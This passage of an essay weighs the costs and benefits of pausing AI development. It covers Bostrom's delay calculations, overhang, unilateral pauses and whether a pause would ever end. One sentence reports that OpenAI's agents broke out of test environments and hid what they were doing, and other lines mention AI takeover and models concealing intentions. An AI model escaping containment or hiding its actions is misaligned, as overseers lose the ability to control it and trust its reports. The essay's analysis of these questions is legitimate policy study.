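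| Starting risk | Yearly cut in remaining risk | Basic formula | Discounted at 3% | Discounted, life twice as good | Basic formula, 0.75% deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months | No delay | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |

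The last column somewhat overstates the longest delays, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But even if 1% of them died each year, the 11 years in the second row would fall only to between eight and nine. Bostrom's finding that the best delays are mostly modest therefore depends heavily on one simplification.

He advises reaching artificial general intelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. In his scenarios, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for another year, removing nearly half of it in total. The best pause often lasts between four and about 16 months.

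If people can also speed up the earlier work, doing so is the best choice in some scenarios. In one, the system would normally be five years away and carry a 20% risk, and the model's optimal launch date is 3.7 years early. These results depend on guesses about safety research and on the same 2.5% death rate. The plan also has the same weakness as the surgical pause, because someone has to recognise the right moment and still have time to spare. Bostrom acknowledges that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months.

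In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom adds up. They disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, but Bostrom's calculation is also open to question. Under it, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would roughly break even if the rest lived for 1,400 years, a trade hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom presents the 97% limit as a first step, and in later versions he gives less weight to each extra year of a long life, which lengthens some delays.

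Bostrom also recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting for them. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. Medical research with existing models can continue during a pause, and it therefore also makes the pause less harmful.

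### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered everyone who might ever live. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future would last a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of its value, which is as much as a one-point cut in the risk saves.

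Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, lists the assumptions behind this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Twice the resources must produce twice the value, and a new population must be able to replace the present one without moral loss. The delay must not make the eventual civilisation worse, and people must not discount the future. Barnett finds the third assumption especially weak. He asks why we should worry so much about giving AI the right values if thousands of years of cultural and biological evolution made no difference to how good a civilisation is.

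*The standard case for delaying AI* adds that an AI takeover might not end civilisation, since the AIs could build their own across the galaxies. Anyone who would value that civilisation as much as a human one has less reason to delay. But nobody knows whether such AIs would have lives worth valuing, and many people care specifically about human survival.

Other dangers also limit how long it makes sense to wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence could reduce most other extinction risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) recommends waiting as long as safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion each year than other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. If other dangers had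 a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and AI a 20% chance, another year would have to cut the AI risk by about 0.08 percentage points. That is far more than the sum over a billion years requires, but about a tenth of the bound based on present lives.

Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks, so better safety methods might lead them to launch sooner and would not always reduce the danger.

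### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In Bostrom's summary, the AI carries a constant risk of extinction each year, and the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people.

A simple version of the problem shows why. Let g be the growth rate while the AI runs and δ the yearly chance of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. They should switch the AI off when

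v = g/δ

Suppose, for illustration, that growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, so the limit is 10, and that v starts at 6. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then, incomes have risen 55-fold and there is a 33% chance that everyone has died. If extra income loses its value faster (a curvature of 2, in economists' terms), v reaches 10 after four and a half years, when incomes are only 57% higher and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

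People who already have most of what they need should therefore take few risks for growth. Jones found that they would tolerate far more danger if AI also reduced deaths. Halving everyone's death rate doubles life expectancy, so by Bostrom's first calculation, that would justify a risk of up to 50% even without any growth. So delay does harm mainly by slowing medical progress, and a pause that exempted medical research would avoid much of that harm.

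### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is unused compute and know-how that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. When large training runs stop, chipmakers usually keep working because their chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms in small experiments. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. When the pause ends, developers can put all the new chips and ideas into one training run.

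The table combines the two rates. Its last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in compute.

| Length of pause | Growth in usable compute from chips and algorithms | Normal progress packed into the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5% | About a week |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3 months |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 5 years | 410-fold | 2.7 years |

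By these figures, a restart recovers about half of the progress that the pause prevented. The other half would have come from bigger budgets. The restart would probably recover less than the table suggests, because researchers could not test their ideas in large runs during the pause.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress. People learn to align models by testing them and correcting their faults. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can use well-tested models to help check the new one. A jump leaves them with a model much stronger than any they have studied, and with less time to react. Belrose attributes nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps. She also expects alignment research to stagnate during a pause, as she thinks it did before 2020, when researchers had no general models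 to study and relied on theory.

This is a serious argument against a pause of several years that ends on a single day. It is much weaker against a six-month halt, after which the jump would amount to three months of progress. Researchers in 2026 also have far better material to study than they did before 2020. OpenAI's agents have broken out of test environments and hidden what they were doing, and researchers can learn plenty from them without building anything stronger.

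There is little direct evidence either way. The AI halts of 2026 were too short to produce a visible jump. The superpowers set off more than 200 nuclear weapons in the two years after their first testing moratorium collapsed, which is a warning, but both sides had been preparing for those tests. Better evidence would come from tracking how much compute companies could put into a single run, and how well small experiments predicted the results of large ones.

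Governments could limit the jump by lifting a pause in stages. Suppose that after five years they raised the permitted size of training runs fourfold every six months, with safety tests in between. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so it would take seven increases over three years to use up the 410-fold overhang. Governments could also limit chip production and some research on algorithms, as the draft treaty against superintelligence does in part. Pacing avoids most of the problem, because developers keep training models and never build up a large overhang. Belrose doubts that politicians would follow a careful timetable, which is a good reason to write the timetable into the rule before the pause begins.

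### Would a pause ever end?

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an open-ended legal ban that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might pass such a ban deliberately or keep extending a short one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators could also set rules so strict that they amount to a ban. American nuclear capacity, for example, has barely grown since 1990, although building a plant is legal.

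Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default. Nobody can strictly prove that a model is not hiding its intentions, so a law requiring such proof might block a restart for decades. The overhang would also make a restart look more frightening the longer the pause went on. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

Several research moratoriums have ended, including those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function experiments. Barnett contrasts them with the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which he says became a permanent ban, but that halt collapsed in 1961 and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. Bans on human cloning are a better example of a moratorium that lasted.

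A permanent AI ban would also be hard to enforce as computing became cheaper. Barnett calculates that even if governments made chips 11 times as expensive, falling costs could cancel the increase within about a decade. He suspects that only a global police state could keep a ban going for more than a few decades. Such a state would be terrible, but a permanent halt is also less likely because it would be so hard to enforce.

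A pause could also become permanent through the AI winter that wolajacy fears. If investors left, only the slow improvement of chips would still drive AI forward. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, so people should go ahead while the money is there.

The fear that a pause would drive investors away partly conflicts with the fear of an overhang. If investors left, companies would buy fewer chips and employ fewer researchers, so less would build up during the pause. A long winter and a huge jump in capabilities could both happen only if the money returned as suddenly as it had left.

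Grace doubts that people would forget such a valuable technology. She compares those who worry that AI development would never restart after a pause to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She also asks why the present generation should trust itself with the decision so much more than later generations.

Her reply works better against a permanent halt than against a 30-year one, which would be almost as bad for many people alive today. Germans gave up nuclear power even though they had not forgotten it. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of lasting 30 years, its average length would be about two and a half years, and the break-even cut in risk would rise from 0.75 points to about 1.8. Some of that cut would come from safety research during the extra years. A fixed end date, or a law that lapses unless legislators renew it, would make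 an accidental extension less likely. But a date can also force a restart before anyone knows how to proceed safely.

### What changes when only one side stops

A unilateral pause delays cures and growth much less than a joint one, because rivals keep working. If the United States stopped for a year with an eight-month lead, and China kept up its pace, Chinese models would reach the American level after eight months. The best AI available anywhere would then start to improve again. By the simple bound, the harm from delay would equal at most 0.5 points of risk instead of 0.75. If one American company stopped while another was level with it, the world would lose almost nothing, but safety researchers would have hardly any extra time.

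| Cost | Everyone stops | One country or company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Later cures and slower growth | For the whole pause | Mostly until a rival catches up |
| Weaker defences | Attackers stop improving too | Attackers may get newer models |
| Financial losses | Across the industry | Mostly for the side that stops |
| Overhang | Builds up everywhere | Rivals use most of it as they go |
| A halt that never ends | Possible if enforcement is strong | Unlikely for the world, possible for one company |

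Bostrom finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it needs no new system of enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and he thinks an international ban would be the most likely to become permanent.

The side that pauses risks losing its lead, and dangerous work may move to places with weaker rules. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to leave for laboratories in countries that have not paused, or to work for them remotely. Other governments with a chance to take the lead might offer these researchers money and chips. Bostrom also warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies to the armed forces, where outsiders would see less of it.

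A country that stopped alone would also have to defend itself with old models against attackers who might soon have better ones. It could reduce this danger by continuing to train models for narrow defensive tasks, such as finding software flaws. But a model that finds flaws can also exploit them, so this exemption would permit some of the research the pause was meant to stop.
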